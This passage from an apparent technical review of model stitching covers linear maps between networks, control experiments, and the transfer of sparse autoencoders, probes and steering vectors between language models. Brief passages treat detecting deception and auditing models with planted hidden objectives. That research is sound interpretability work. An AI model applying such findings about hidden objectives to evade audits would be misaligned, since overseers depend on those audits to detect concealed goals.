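Task-loss matching can join layers at very different depths, so its score is a poor guide to which layers correspond. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance the layer about 44% of the way through each of their three language models. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in one model and picked the layer in the other whose activations correlated best with it. Either method is better than trying every pair of layers and reporting the best stitch, unless the final score uses fresh data.

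The direction of the map depends on the finding being transferred. Moving a steering vector v from A to B requires a map P from A to B, which turns v into Pv. Using A's probe on B requires a map from B to A, so that the probe can read B's activations in A's space. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the two maps separately, and neither is the inverse of the other. A good stitch from A into B is therefore only weak evidence that a probe from A will work on B.

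The two directions can also differ a lot in quality, which a single score for a pair of models would hide. Mai and colleagues included CLIP, an older image model that did worse than DINOv2 in their tests. At layer 22, the hybrid with DINOv2 as sender and CLIP as receiver reached 71.9%, while the reverse reached 64.0%. They suggest that a weak sender discards information that even a strong receiver can't recover.

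### What the training data leave open

Mai and colleagues found that general data can be enough for ordinary tasks. They fitted maps by final-feature matching on 1.1 million general images and compared them with maps fitted on the test task's own training images. The general maps were less than a point worse in both directions on satellite images, and slightly better at distinguishing moth and butterfly species.

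Maps fit less well for specific concepts in language models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on held-out texts of the same kind, but only 13–47% on the texts used to test truthfulness and sentiment. They acknowledge that part of the weakness of their transferred steering vectors may come from the maps rather than the models.

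Rare behaviour is harder still, and a simple calculation shows why. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty α on large entries in the matrix. Suppose that a direction in A is active with size 1 on k training tokens, and independent of everything else. Ridge regression then recovers a fraction of roughly

k / (k + α)

of its true counterpart in B. Take a million training tokens and α = 100, purely for illustration. A property present on one token in ten comes through at 99.9% of its strength, but a property present on one token in 100,000 comes through at 9%. If a steering vector combines the two in equal parts, its image in B consists almost entirely of the common part, and making the vector longer doesn't restore the balance. A property that never occurs in the training text gets no counterpart at all. Without the penalty, the data would place no constraint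 on where the map sends it.

Behaviour such as deception may be this rare in ordinary text. The obvious fix is to add texts in which the behaviour occurs and to report the fit separately on held-out texts of that kind. Under direct matching, the added texts need no labels.

The added texts should be varied, because a map can learn accidental cues in its training data. Athanasiadis and colleagues also fitted stitches on images with their telltale coloured pixels when neither network had been trained on that cue. The standard stitches learned to exploit it under every objective they tried. If all the deceptive transcripts in a training set share the same format, a map could likewise transfer the format but not the deception.

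| Choice | What speaks for it |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal map | A success shows the most, since the map can only rotate or reflect |
| Affine map | Every direction has exactly one counterpart, and least squares finds the map exactly |
| Nonlinear map | It connects more pairs of layers, so a failure is stronger evidence of incompatibility |
| Task-loss matching | It tests interchange itself, and a failure from a good starting point is informative |
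| Direct matching | It needs no labels and tends to keep activations in B's normal range |
| Matching final or all later features | It counts errors by their effect on B's later layers |
| Layers fixed in advance | Nobody can pick the pair that happens to score best |
| Map from A to B | It carries steering vectors from A to B |
| Map from B to A | It lets A's probe read B's activations |
| General training data | They are plentiful and can be enough for common properties |
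| Added texts showing the behaviour | They constrain the map where the finding applies |

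## Controls that show whether a good stitch means anything

A hybrid's score means little without comparison to the score of a hybrid whose sender clearly lacks the information the receiver normally uses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built several such senders for image classifiers, and many of them stitched perfectly.

### Colours, noise and birdsong

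The main experiments use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. In one version, which we call the matched images, each digit always has the same background colour, so every 0 is on red, every 1 is on green, and so on. Smith and colleagues trained one classifier to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to name the colour while the digit varied at random. Both do well on the matched images, one by using shape and the other by using colour. They then joined the colour classifier's early layers to the digit classifier's late layers, using task-loss matching on the matched images. The hybrid was more accurate than the digit classifier alone at all five cuts, reaching 99.9% at the earliest cut compared with the digit classifier's 97.8%.

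The colour classifier's early layers might still preserve the digit's shape, so this result doesn't prove that the hybrid worked by colour. For a stricter test, Smith and colleagues stitched a classifier trained on plain patches of colour into one trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the map only on colour patches, and it had to make the digit classifier answer "0" to red, "1" to green, and so on. The hybrid scored 100% at every cut, while the digit classifier itself scores 99.0% on greyscale digits.

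They then moved on to the larger networks listed in the table. "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class, so a classifier has to rely on shape. The noise sender is a set of 1,000 random vectors rather than a network, with one vector per class and small random variations around each.

| Sender | Receiver | Data for training and testing the map | First cut | Last cut | Comparison: receiver alone |
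|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet classifier | Noise | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% on ImageNet |
| ImageNet classifier | Birdsong classifier | Photos from ten ImageNet classes | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% on birdsong |
| ImageNet classifier | Stylized classifier | ImageNet photos | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% on ImageNet |
| Stylized classifier | ImageNet classifier | Stylized images | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% on ImageNet |

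The noise hybrid failed at the first two cuts, reached 96.6% at the third, and scored 100% from there on. The birdsong classifier sorts spectrograms of ten kinds of bird, and in the hybrid its ten outputs stand for ten kinds of photograph. (The paper's prose describes this pair the other way round, but its figures are for ImageNet as the sender.)

Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier, joined it back to itself, and trained the connecting map with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. Stitches at later cuts were about as accurate as the intact network, but those at earlier cuts lost some accuracy. The sender's activations for a 7 must differ from the receiver's usual activations for an 8, because otherwise the original network couldn't tell the two digits apart.

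### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering in the sender's activations. If the activations form a well-separated cluster for each class, the map only has to move each cluster to where the receiver outputs the desired label, regardless of what the clusters were originally based on. The receiver and the map together act as a "complex but fixed probe" of the sender.

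At the last cut of the ImageNet classifier, linear algebra alone guarantees that a perfect hybrid exists for noise, provided the noise forms small clouds around 1,000 random vectors. The activations there have 2,048 coordinates, so the 1,000 vectors are almost surely linearly independent, and some matrix maps them to any 1,000 targets.

To test the explanation, Smith and colleagues widened the clouds of noise they had stitched into an MNIST classifier. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 1.0, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the receiver on its own. An experimenter can therefore tune noise to give almost any stitching penalty.

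This also makes the comparison figures in the table hard to interpret. The noise hybrid's 100% and the ImageNet classifier's 76.1% are scores on different tasks, and the experimenter chooses how easy the noise task is. Likewise, the birdsong hybrid's 88.4% is a score on photographs, while the 78.0% is a score on birdsong. These hybrids prove that a network's late layers can sort inputs unrelated to anything in its training, but not that the sender represents those inputs "better" than the receiver represents its own.

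Even on a shared task, a stitched network's outperforming the receiver proves little. The colour-patch classifier's early layers raised the digit classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit classifier's early layers raised the colour-patch classifier's from 68.6% to 98.5%. The stitching penalty was negative in both directions, so a negative penalty can't mean that the sender has the better representation. Stitching the digit classifier to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the map must have learned something about the test images.

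A self-stitch is a fairer baseline than the unmodified network. In the satellite-image experiments by Mai and colleagues, DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 22 reached 69.9%, only about two points below its hybrid with SigLIP 2.

### What a failed stitch shows

The Stylized classifier did not stitch into the ImageNet classifier at any cut, if the standard is the receiver's accuracy on its own task. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely because the Stylized classifier is not very good than because a network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture represent different things. The Stylized classifier gets only 56% of Stylized images right, so its activations don't separate the classes well enough for any map to do much better.

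A stitch can also fail because the map was poorly trained. Smith and colleagues trained each map for their large networks for 20 passes through the data without tuning, and they suspect that noise would have stitched into earlier ImageNet layers with more training. In VGG19, an older image network, the same noise gave accuracies from 40% to 80% at one difficult cut, depending on the map's random starting point. Before treating a failed stitch as evidence that two networks differ, one should at least start the map from the least-squares solution, repeat the training, and check that a linear classifier can do the task from the sender's activations.

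### How far the criticism reaches

Most of the striking results come from training the map on a task different from the receiver's. A researcher comparing two language models would run both on the same text with the same next-token prediction task, and would not switch one of them to a different task such as labelling red as "0". Smith and colleagues changed the task deliberately to rule out leaked information, and they acknowledge that this departs from Bansal and colleagues' original method.

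The remaining test within the original method stitched the colour classifier into the digit classifier on images where the cues agree. In that test, an untrained sender with random weights also beat the receiver's own accuracy. Ten flat colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through random layers, and a linear classifier on an untrained ResNet-18 separated them perfectly at every depth. The images were therefore too easy for a good stitch to mean much. When Smith and colleagues used images with uninformative colours and a VGG19 network, the untrained sender did worse the deeper the cut, as Bansal and colleagues had found.

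Relabelling also gets harder as the number of labels grows. GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A linear map can send 768 independent vectors anywhere, but those choices determine where it sends every other vector, so it can't attach an arbitrary next token to each of 50,257 clusters. A hybrid that predicts ordinary text well is therefore much stronger evidence than one that sorts inputs into ten classes, though it is still only evidence about token prediction, which a rare property may hardly affect.

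Direct matching constrains the map further, because every training input supplies a whole target vector. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves a bound for linear maps and squared loss, which can be written as

√(hybrid's loss) ≤ √(B's own loss) + κ · √(matching error)

Here the matching error is the average squared distance between the mapped activations and B's own, and κ is the largest factor by which B's late layers can magnify a difference. A close match therefore guarantees a good hybrid if κ is moderate, but a hybrid can be good without a close match.

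The guarantee depends on pairing activations from the same input. Smith and colleagues also worked with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. They joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. They trained the map between the two to bring each garment's activations close to the digit encoder's activations for a digit chosen by an algorithm. The hybrid turned clothes into clear, digit-like images. Its mapped activations were close to those the decoder normally receives but had nothing to do with the input.

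Two parts of the criticism still apply to direct matching. The first is that class clusters alone can produce a high score. If a sender's activations reveal only the class of an image, the best map sends each class to the average of B's activations for that class, and R² equals the share of B's variance that lies between classes. That share can be close to 1 near the output of a good classifier, because the final layers tend to gather activations into one cluster per class, as Balogh and Jelasity note. A near-perfect fit there may therefore show only that the sender's activations identify which of ten classes an image belongs to. Athanasiadis and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in their classifier trained on telltale coloured pixels. In VGG-16 and vision transformers, direct matching often rated it as unlike the ordinary classifier in the earlier layers, but the similarity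 returned in the deeper layers of VGG-16 and in the very last layer of the transformers.

A stitch can also fit well because two cues occur together. Suppose A represents cue a and not b, B represents b and not a, and both cues have mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation in the training data is ρ, least squares sends A's direction for a to ρ times B's direction for b, and explains ρ² of b's variance. With ρ = 0.9, that is 81%, and the fit will be just as good on fresh data of the same kind. But the map would turn a steering vector for a in A into a steering vector for b in B. On data where a and b are uncorrelated, R² falls to −ρ², or −81%, which is much worse than always predicting the average. If A also represents b, the map can use that direction instead, and the fit holds. Distinguishing these cases requires testing on data where the correlation between the cues is broken.

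### Testing the match in both directions

Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the problem to testing in only one direction. Ordinary stitching tests whether B can use A's activations, which they call forward compatibility. They add backward compatibility, which means that B should treat two inputs alike if A represents them identically at the cut. The hybrid receives only A's activations, so it has to treat such inputs alike. If B treats them differently, the hybrid can't agree with B on both.

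Their test, which exposed the classifier trained on coloured pixels, combines the two requirements:

1. For each training image x, start from an image of random noise, x′, and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until A's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x.
2. Train the map on the generated images, so that the hybrid's response to x′ matches B's own response to x′. The response can be the activations at the cut, the later features or the output probabilities.
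3. Test the hybrid on ordinary images, and compare its output probabilities with B's image by image.

If B responds to x′ much as it does to x, the result is close to ordinary stitching. If B still responds to x′ as it does to noise, the map learns the wrong targets and the hybrid disagrees with B on ordinary images. The true labels are no use in step 2, because x′ would inherit the label of x. As a check, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained maps on the generated images with true labels. These maps did about as well as ordinary stitches, which suggests that A still sorts the generated images into the right classes.

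The two-way test distinguishes networks that look similar under ordinary stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and the network trained on coloured pixels. In the deep layers, all four had high similarity under ordinary stitching. Under the two-way test, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's.

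Two-way training also reduced the hybrid's use of cues that neither network had learned. For a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes, the measure was the hybrid's agreement with the receiver on images containing pixels that indicated the class, minus its agreement when those pixels were swapped between classes. A larger difference means the hybrid relies more on the pixels. After two-way training, the difference was often near zero.

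A third comparison included networks trained to resist adversarial images, which carry tiny changes designed to cause errors. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these robust networks and standard ones are functionally alike. The two-way test showed clear differences between the two kinds, and the greatest similarity between pairs of robust networks.

The test is strict, perhaps too strict, because two networks could agree on every photograph they are ever shown and still respond differently to the strange generated images. The version of the test that matches output probabilities also failed in a larger vision transformer, even when the network was stitched to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of similarity to check the results against.

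This control also misses features that don't affect network B's output on the test data. The XOR networks described earlier would pass, because network B gives the same output for the two inputs that network A merges.

Language models need a different procedure, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps, and because these models almost never give two prompts identical activations. One workable substitute is to find passages with unusually close activations in A and check whether their activations are also close in B. There is some reason to expect that they often are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the idea that models are converging on a shared representation of the world. After correcting for chance, it found little evidence that models' overall geometry converges, but it still found significant agreement between models about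 which inputs are near neighbours.

### Chance levels for language models

This kind of correction also matters for direct matching, because a large enough map can fit well by chance. If A has 4,096 coordinates, an unpenalised linear map fitted on 5,000 token positions will explain about 82% of the variance on those positions (4,096 ÷ 4,999), even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. With 1.7 million positions, the figure drops to about 0.2%. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted ridge maps between language models on that many positions, and they explained 61% of the variance on average over twelve ordered pairs, far more than chance would produce.

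To find the chance level, a researcher can shuffle the pairs, so that A's activations on one text go with B's activations on another, and fit the map again. If the real score is the best from many layer pairs, each shuffled score should also be the best from those pairs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for similarity measures by applying each shuffle to every layer and then taking the best score, as it does for the real data.

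Beating that level is easy because the two models receive the same words. A fairer baseline is a map fitted from the current token alone, which predicts B's average activation for that token. This is the text counterpart of the sender that carries only class information. Anything the real sender explains beyond this baseline must come from context.

An untrained language model can also be a surprisingly good sender. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A standard automated score of feature interpretability was about the same for both. It fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector in place of its embedding. Other measures do separate trained from untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There*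 (2026) searched for 175 features in each of three recent models and in untrained versions of them. It found none in the untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in that of Mistral 7B. The untrained models' average scores were still between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. So a probe or feature that mostly tracks particular words may transfer from a network that has learned nothing.

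### Five controls to run

Each control should use the same kind of map, the same cut and the same amount of data as the real stitch.

1. A noise sender. For task-loss matching, replace the sender's activations with one random vector per class plus a little noise. If this hybrid does as well as the real one, the task requires only separable classes, and the real score is no evidence of shared information. If it does badly after thorough training, the map can't simply relabel clusters. For direct matching, fit the map from the class or the current token alone, and credit the real sender only with what it explains beyond that.

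2. An untrained sender with the same architecture. If it matches the real sender, everything the stitch needs was already easy to read from the input. A clear gap shows that the sender's training contributed something, but that may not be what the receiver uses. In Smith and colleagues' digit experiments, the colour classifier beat the untrained network too.

3. Shuffled labels. Apply one fixed permutation to the classes and train the map again. Success means that the map can attach any label to any cluster, so the score with correct labels shows only that the clusters exist. Failure at a cut where the correct labels work is a good sign, because the sender's classes then fit the receiver's in a way that an arbitrary assignment doesn't. For direct matching, shuffle the pairs of activations instead. A real fit no better than the shuffled one on held-out text means that the map has found nothing.

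4. A sender known to use another cue. To transfer a finding about harmful requests, for instance, one could train a model to recognise them by a formatting quirk and stitch it into the target on text with that quirk. If it stitches as well as the real source model does, the score can't show which cue the source uses. If it stitches worse, the method can detect at least this difference.

5. Held-out data on which the cues disagree. These might be harmful requests in innocent wording and harmless ones full of alarming words. If the hybrid follows the receiver on them, the source's activations contain the cue that the receiver relies on, in a form its late layers can use. If agreement collapses, the map was carrying something that merely accompanied the cue in training. This control bears most directly on transfer and needs no extra network, although someone has to think of the rival cue first.

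## Transferring features and sparse autoencoders

Training a linear map between two models takes far less compute than training an SAE, so Chen and colleagues used such maps to transfer whole SAEs from a smaller language model (A) to a larger one of the same family (B). They did this for three pairs: Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Two maps trained together

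Write a for A's activation at some token and b for B's activation at the same token. The up map turns a into an imitation of b, and the down map turns b into an imitation of a:

up(a) = Ua + u

down(b) = Db + v

Here U and D are matrices, and u and v are constant vectors. Chen and colleagues trained both maps at once by minimising the average of

‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + ‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

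The first half of this sum measures the direct matching error in each direction. The second half penalises the maps for failing to invert each other, which matters because a transferred SAE has to map B's activations down into A's space and back up. The training text was 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, with special tokens removed.

To pair the layers, they measured correlation with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method first reduces each layer's activations to the directions along which they vary most. It then finds the combination of directions in one layer that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other, repeats the search for further, uncorrelated pairs, and averages the correlations. Rotating or stretching the activations does not change these correlations, so the average is high when a linear map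 could connect the two layers well. The procedure paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small (out of 12) with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium (out of 24), and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (out of 26) with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B (out of 42).

### What counts as a successful stitch

The table shows next-token prediction loss. In the last two columns, the activations go through both maps and back into the model they came from.

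| Pair | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A to B and back | B to A and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m / 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B / 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

All six one-way hybrids predict text worse than either of the models they join. Chen and colleagues still describe the hybrids' performance as close to the original models' and attribute the shortfall to the weaker model of each pair. That explanation fits the hybrid of GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, but not the hybrid of Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-2-9B. If the 2B model's information were the only limit, the hybrid would do about as well as the 2B model. Instead, the probability it gives the correct next token is, on geometric average, less than half the 2B model's.

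One stitch succeeded if success means matching the sender, but none did if it means matching the receiver. The hybrids do meet a much lower standard, since they predict text rather than noise. The conference version of the paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), calls the representation spaces of small and large models "highly similar", which is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result.

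Percentages don't settle the matter either. The Gemma hybrid's loss is 39% above the receiver's, but that figure doesn't tell us how bad a useless stitch would be. *SharedSAE* uses a better scale, on which 1 is the untouched model and 0 is the same model with its activations replaced by their average. Its method is to train one dictionary for four models, each with its own encoder and decoder. When one model's encoder supplied the features and another's decoder turned them into activations, the receiving model scored 0.94 on average, compared with 0.95–0.97 when it used its own encoder. Even so, its output probabilities strayed about twice as far from normal as they did with its own encoder. (The cut was about 85% of the way through each model, which leaves few layers in which an error could grow.)

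The round-trip results in the last two columns are much better, but they test something else. The trip from A to B and back doesn't run any of B's layers. Almost any matrix that maps A's activations into a wider space has an exact inverse on them, so even a random up map would give a perfect score with the right down map. The trip from B to A and back is more informative because it shows how well B works after its activations have passed through a narrower space. This raises GPT-2 medium's loss by only 0.04, but this small increase doesn't show that the narrowed activations resemble A's own. When GPT-2 small's late layers receive them, the loss is 3.35, compared with its usual 3.07.

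### Rewriting the weights of an SAE

Besides its dictionary directions dᵢ, an SAE has an encoder, with a detector eᵢ and an offset tᵢ for each feature i. On A's activations, the SAE computes

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · a + tᵢ)

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where σ sets weak activations to zero. To apply this SAE to B, bring b down into A's space, run the SAE there, and send the reconstruction back up. Substituting the two maps gives

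fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · (Db + v) + tᵢ) = σ((Dᵀeᵢ) · b + (eᵢ · v + tᵢ))

b ≈ U(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c) + u = f₁(Ud₁) + f₂(Ud₂) + … + (Uc + u)

This has the form of an ordinary SAE on B and no longer requires running A. The new detector is Dᵀeᵢ, the new dictionary direction is Udᵢ, and the constants of the two maps affect only the offsets.

A transferred feature's detector depends on the down map and its direction depends on the up map, so one can be right while the other is wrong. If only the up map is poor for a feature, the feature will be active on the right texts but have the wrong direction.

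### The rank limit

A's SAE can capture only the information about b that D preserves. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 coordinates and GPT-2 medium's has 1,024, so D has 768 rows and 1,024 columns. At least 1,024 − 768 = 256 independent directions n in GPT-2 medium therefore satisfy Dn = 0, and adding any of them to b doesn't change the activation of any transferred feature. The decoder is limited too, since the directions Udᵢ all lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions. A larger dictionary doesn't help, because even 32,000 transferred features would lie in that same subspace. For the Gemma pair, with widths of 2,304 and 3,584, at least 1,280 dimensions are missing, more than a third of the larger model's space.

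Few features would vanish completely. If a feature of GPT-2 medium pointed in a random direction, on average a quarter of its squared length would lie in the missing dimensions, so the transferred SAE would still capture most of it. But training drops the dimensions that vary little or that A cannot predict, which could include some that represent a rare behaviour only the larger model has learned.

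Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, measured the effect of such a limit. They connected five language models to a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, with one linear encoder and one linear decoder per model and a small shared network on each side. Four of the models are no wider than the shared space, and encoding and decoding their activations preserved about 99% of the variance. For OLMo-2-7B, which is 4,096 wide, it preserved only 77%. A figure near 75% is expected, because the shared space has three quarters of OLMo's dimensions and Kim and colleagues had rescaled the activations so that all directions varied about equally. Without the rescaling, the loss would be smaller, because the map could discard the directions that vary least.

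They also trained a single SAE in the shared space, using only the four narrower models, and then connected OLMo. On the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of its 32 strongest features with each of the other models, which shared as many with each other. More than a quarter of OLMo's rescaled variance never reached the SAE, but this loss was not visible in the feature agreement.

### How well the transferred SAEs work

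Chen and colleagues measured the share of variance that each SAE left unexplained and how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. For comparison, the last column repeats how much the round trip through A's space degrades B without any SAE.

| Pair | Unexplained variance: original on A | Unexplained variance: transferred to B | Added loss: original on A | Added loss: transferred to B | Added loss: round trip alone |
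|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The transferred SAEs beat random ones but are much worse than the originals. For Gemma, unexplained variance doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. An added loss of 0.96 would raise GPT-2 medium's loss to about 3.73, far worse than that of GPT-2 small on its own.

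Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation. It may be a large part of the explanation for Gemma, where the round trip accounts for a loss of 0.30 and the SAE's own errors in the original model for 0.50, together close to the transferred SAE's 0.85. In GPT-2, the same two losses total only 0.12, compared with 0.96 for the transferred SAE. Such losses needn't add up exactly, but this gap is too big for missing dimensions to explain. More likely, the down map's output differs from the activations that GPT-2 small's SAE was trained to reconstruct. GPT-2 small's late layers also did worse on that output (3.35 in the earlier table).

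### Using the transferred SAE as a starting point

Chen and colleagues improved the transferred SAEs by training them further. On Pythia-160m, an SAE that started from transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation used for the stitch, which was only about 1% of a full SAE training run.

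The saving in computation doesn't account for collecting the activations or training the small model's SAE. Training that SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large model's, so the saving helps only people who already have the small model's SAE or want both SAEs. For small dictionaries, the stitch can take more computation than it saves. In rough power-law fits for the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the advantage shrinks as the compute budget grows.

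During this further training, the transferred features turned less from their starting directions than random ones did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stitch puts features close to the right directions. It probably does, but the starting directions may also influence the final ones. *SharedSAE* compares two SAEs trained on Qwen3-1.7B from different random starts. The typical feature's activations correlated at 0.77 with those of its best match in the other SAE, compared with 0.45 between SAEs of different models. If one model allows several different dictionaries, an SAE trained on B from A's features may learn a dictionary more like A's than it would have from a random start.

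Transferring features seems to require some training on the target model. In another *SharedSAE* experiment, the researchers attached Gemma 3 1B to a finished dictionary built from three other models. The dictionary explained 69% as much variance as Gemma's own SAE when they used only a linear alignment to one of those models, and 98% as much when they trained an encoder and decoder for Gemma and left the features unchanged.

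### Which features carried over

Average scores hide large differences between features. To compare features individually, Chen and colleagues calculated an attribution score for each one at every token by multiplying the feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the actual next token. They then correlated the scores of the original feature in A with those of the transferred feature in B. A high correlation means that the two features are active in similar places and push towards similar predictions.

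They also sorted the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each test sentence several times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the meaning, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted features active on every version as structural, such as one for nouns after "the", and the rest as semantic, such as one for geometric concepts. The sorting is noisy. It labels a feature for the word "But" as structural because the rewriting keeps that word, and a feature for words ending in "-bility" as semantic.

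Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly, and some features had their effect reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. The experiment can't test this directly, because every feature in it comes from the smaller model. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for the structural features' success, which is that these features are active more often, so minimizing squared error favors preserving them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing structural and semantic features that are equally common.

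A few features have known functions, such as entropy features, which control how confident a prediction is. They add a large vector to the residual stream in directions that hardly favour any particular token. The model rescales the stream before reading out its prediction, so this addition weakens everything else in the stream. Chen and colleagues found two entropy features in GPT-2 small's SAE. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, both still had large activations and pointed in directions with little effect on particular tokens. This is good evidence that the transfer preserved their geometry, but the test didn't measure whether they made GPT-2 medium's predictions less confident.

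The remaining case is an attention-deactivation feature. It switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text, which carries little information. When Chen and colleagues removed the feature's contribution to one head's input in GPT-2 small, the head's attention to the first token fell. After transferring the feature to GPT-2 medium, they found one head that behaved the same way and another that the feature switched on instead. They call this somewhat mysterious, but it is less so given that every head reads the residual stream through its own weights, so the same direction can affect different heads differently. GPT-2 medium has 224 heads after the cut, and finding one that responds as expected is much easier than predicting which one will.

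### Probes and language steering

Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, testing them on eight yes/no classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the 1 to 50 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features in Pythia-70m. When applied unchanged to Pythia-160m through the down map, the probes beat probes on random features on most datasets, but did poorly on those about code and language. After retraining on labelled activations from Pythia-160m, with the same features, they performed almost as well as probes built from that model's own SAE. The features evidently contained the information required for classification, but the original probe weights no longer suited them. Probes trained on the whole residual stream transferred well without retraining, with about the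 same accuracy as probes trained on Pythia-160m.

Chen and colleagues tried to steer Gemma to answer English prompts in one of 20 other European languages. The steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on text in that language and on English text. They still needed samples of the language in the target model to set the strength of the transferred vector. The table shows how often the answers to 163 prompts were in the right language. Without steering, this almost never happened.

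| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 1% | 1% | 62% | 18% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

The transferred vectors worked more than half the time for the same six languages in both directions: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. For most of the others they did little or nothing. Languages that were more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better, as one would expect if the maps were fitted mainly to common properties. The probes' poor results on code and language may have the same cause.

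The target's own vector isn't always a good baseline. In Gemma-2-9B, the model's own French vector worked 9% of the time, while the one transferred from the smaller model worked 69% of the time. Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the transferred vector's success rate by that of the target's own vector and capping the result at 1. By this measure, Polish and Romanian count as perfect transfers to the 9B model, although the transferred vectors worked only about 1% of the time.

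Steering vectors for format instructions, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well, especially from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps were never trained on the markers that separate speakers in a chat. The steering vectors came from the end of the prompt, where those markers matter.

### Why a transferred feature is only a candidate

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that once a linear map connects a new model to an SAE with labelled features, the new model "inherits the interpretability" of that SAE. They mapped labels from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B onto three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and report that searching and steering by label work robustly. However, their examples show that the same label can match different content in different models. For the label "Dream-related phenomena and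 vivid experiences", the search in the base model returned a feature active on a sentence about dreams. In the instruction-tuned version, the sample text was about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and in a version trained for reasoning, it was about someone dozing on a plane.

A transferred feature is best called a candidate feature until someone tests it in B. Its detector is a guess about when the feature is active in B, its direction is a guess about what adding it would do there, and its label describes texts that activated the feature in A. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong.

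*SharedSAE* shows that a label can describe what a feature responds to much better than it describes the effect of changing that feature, even when the dictionary is trained on all the models together. The researchers took labels that described a feature clearly in at least one of four models and scored them in all four. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels averaged 0.85 for how well the feature responded to text matching its label, but only 0.21 for whether changing the feature produced the labelled concept. SAEs trained for a single model scored 0.32–0.41 on the second measure, so part of the problem is with SAE features in general. A feature that was clear in one model was usually clear in the others, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for the effect of changing it was only 0.37.

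Testing the candidates also can't reveal what the dictionary lacks. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers built reference dictionaries from several models and used them to audit two others, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They planted three hidden objectives in each. In all six cases, the objective was the top-ranked feature in the part of the activations that the reference dictionary did not cover, and the researchers could suppress it there. Anyone auditing a model with a transferred SAE should therefore also train new features on whatever that SAE leaves unexplained, which for Gemma-2-9B was 42% of the variance.

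## Reading a property and changing it transfer differently

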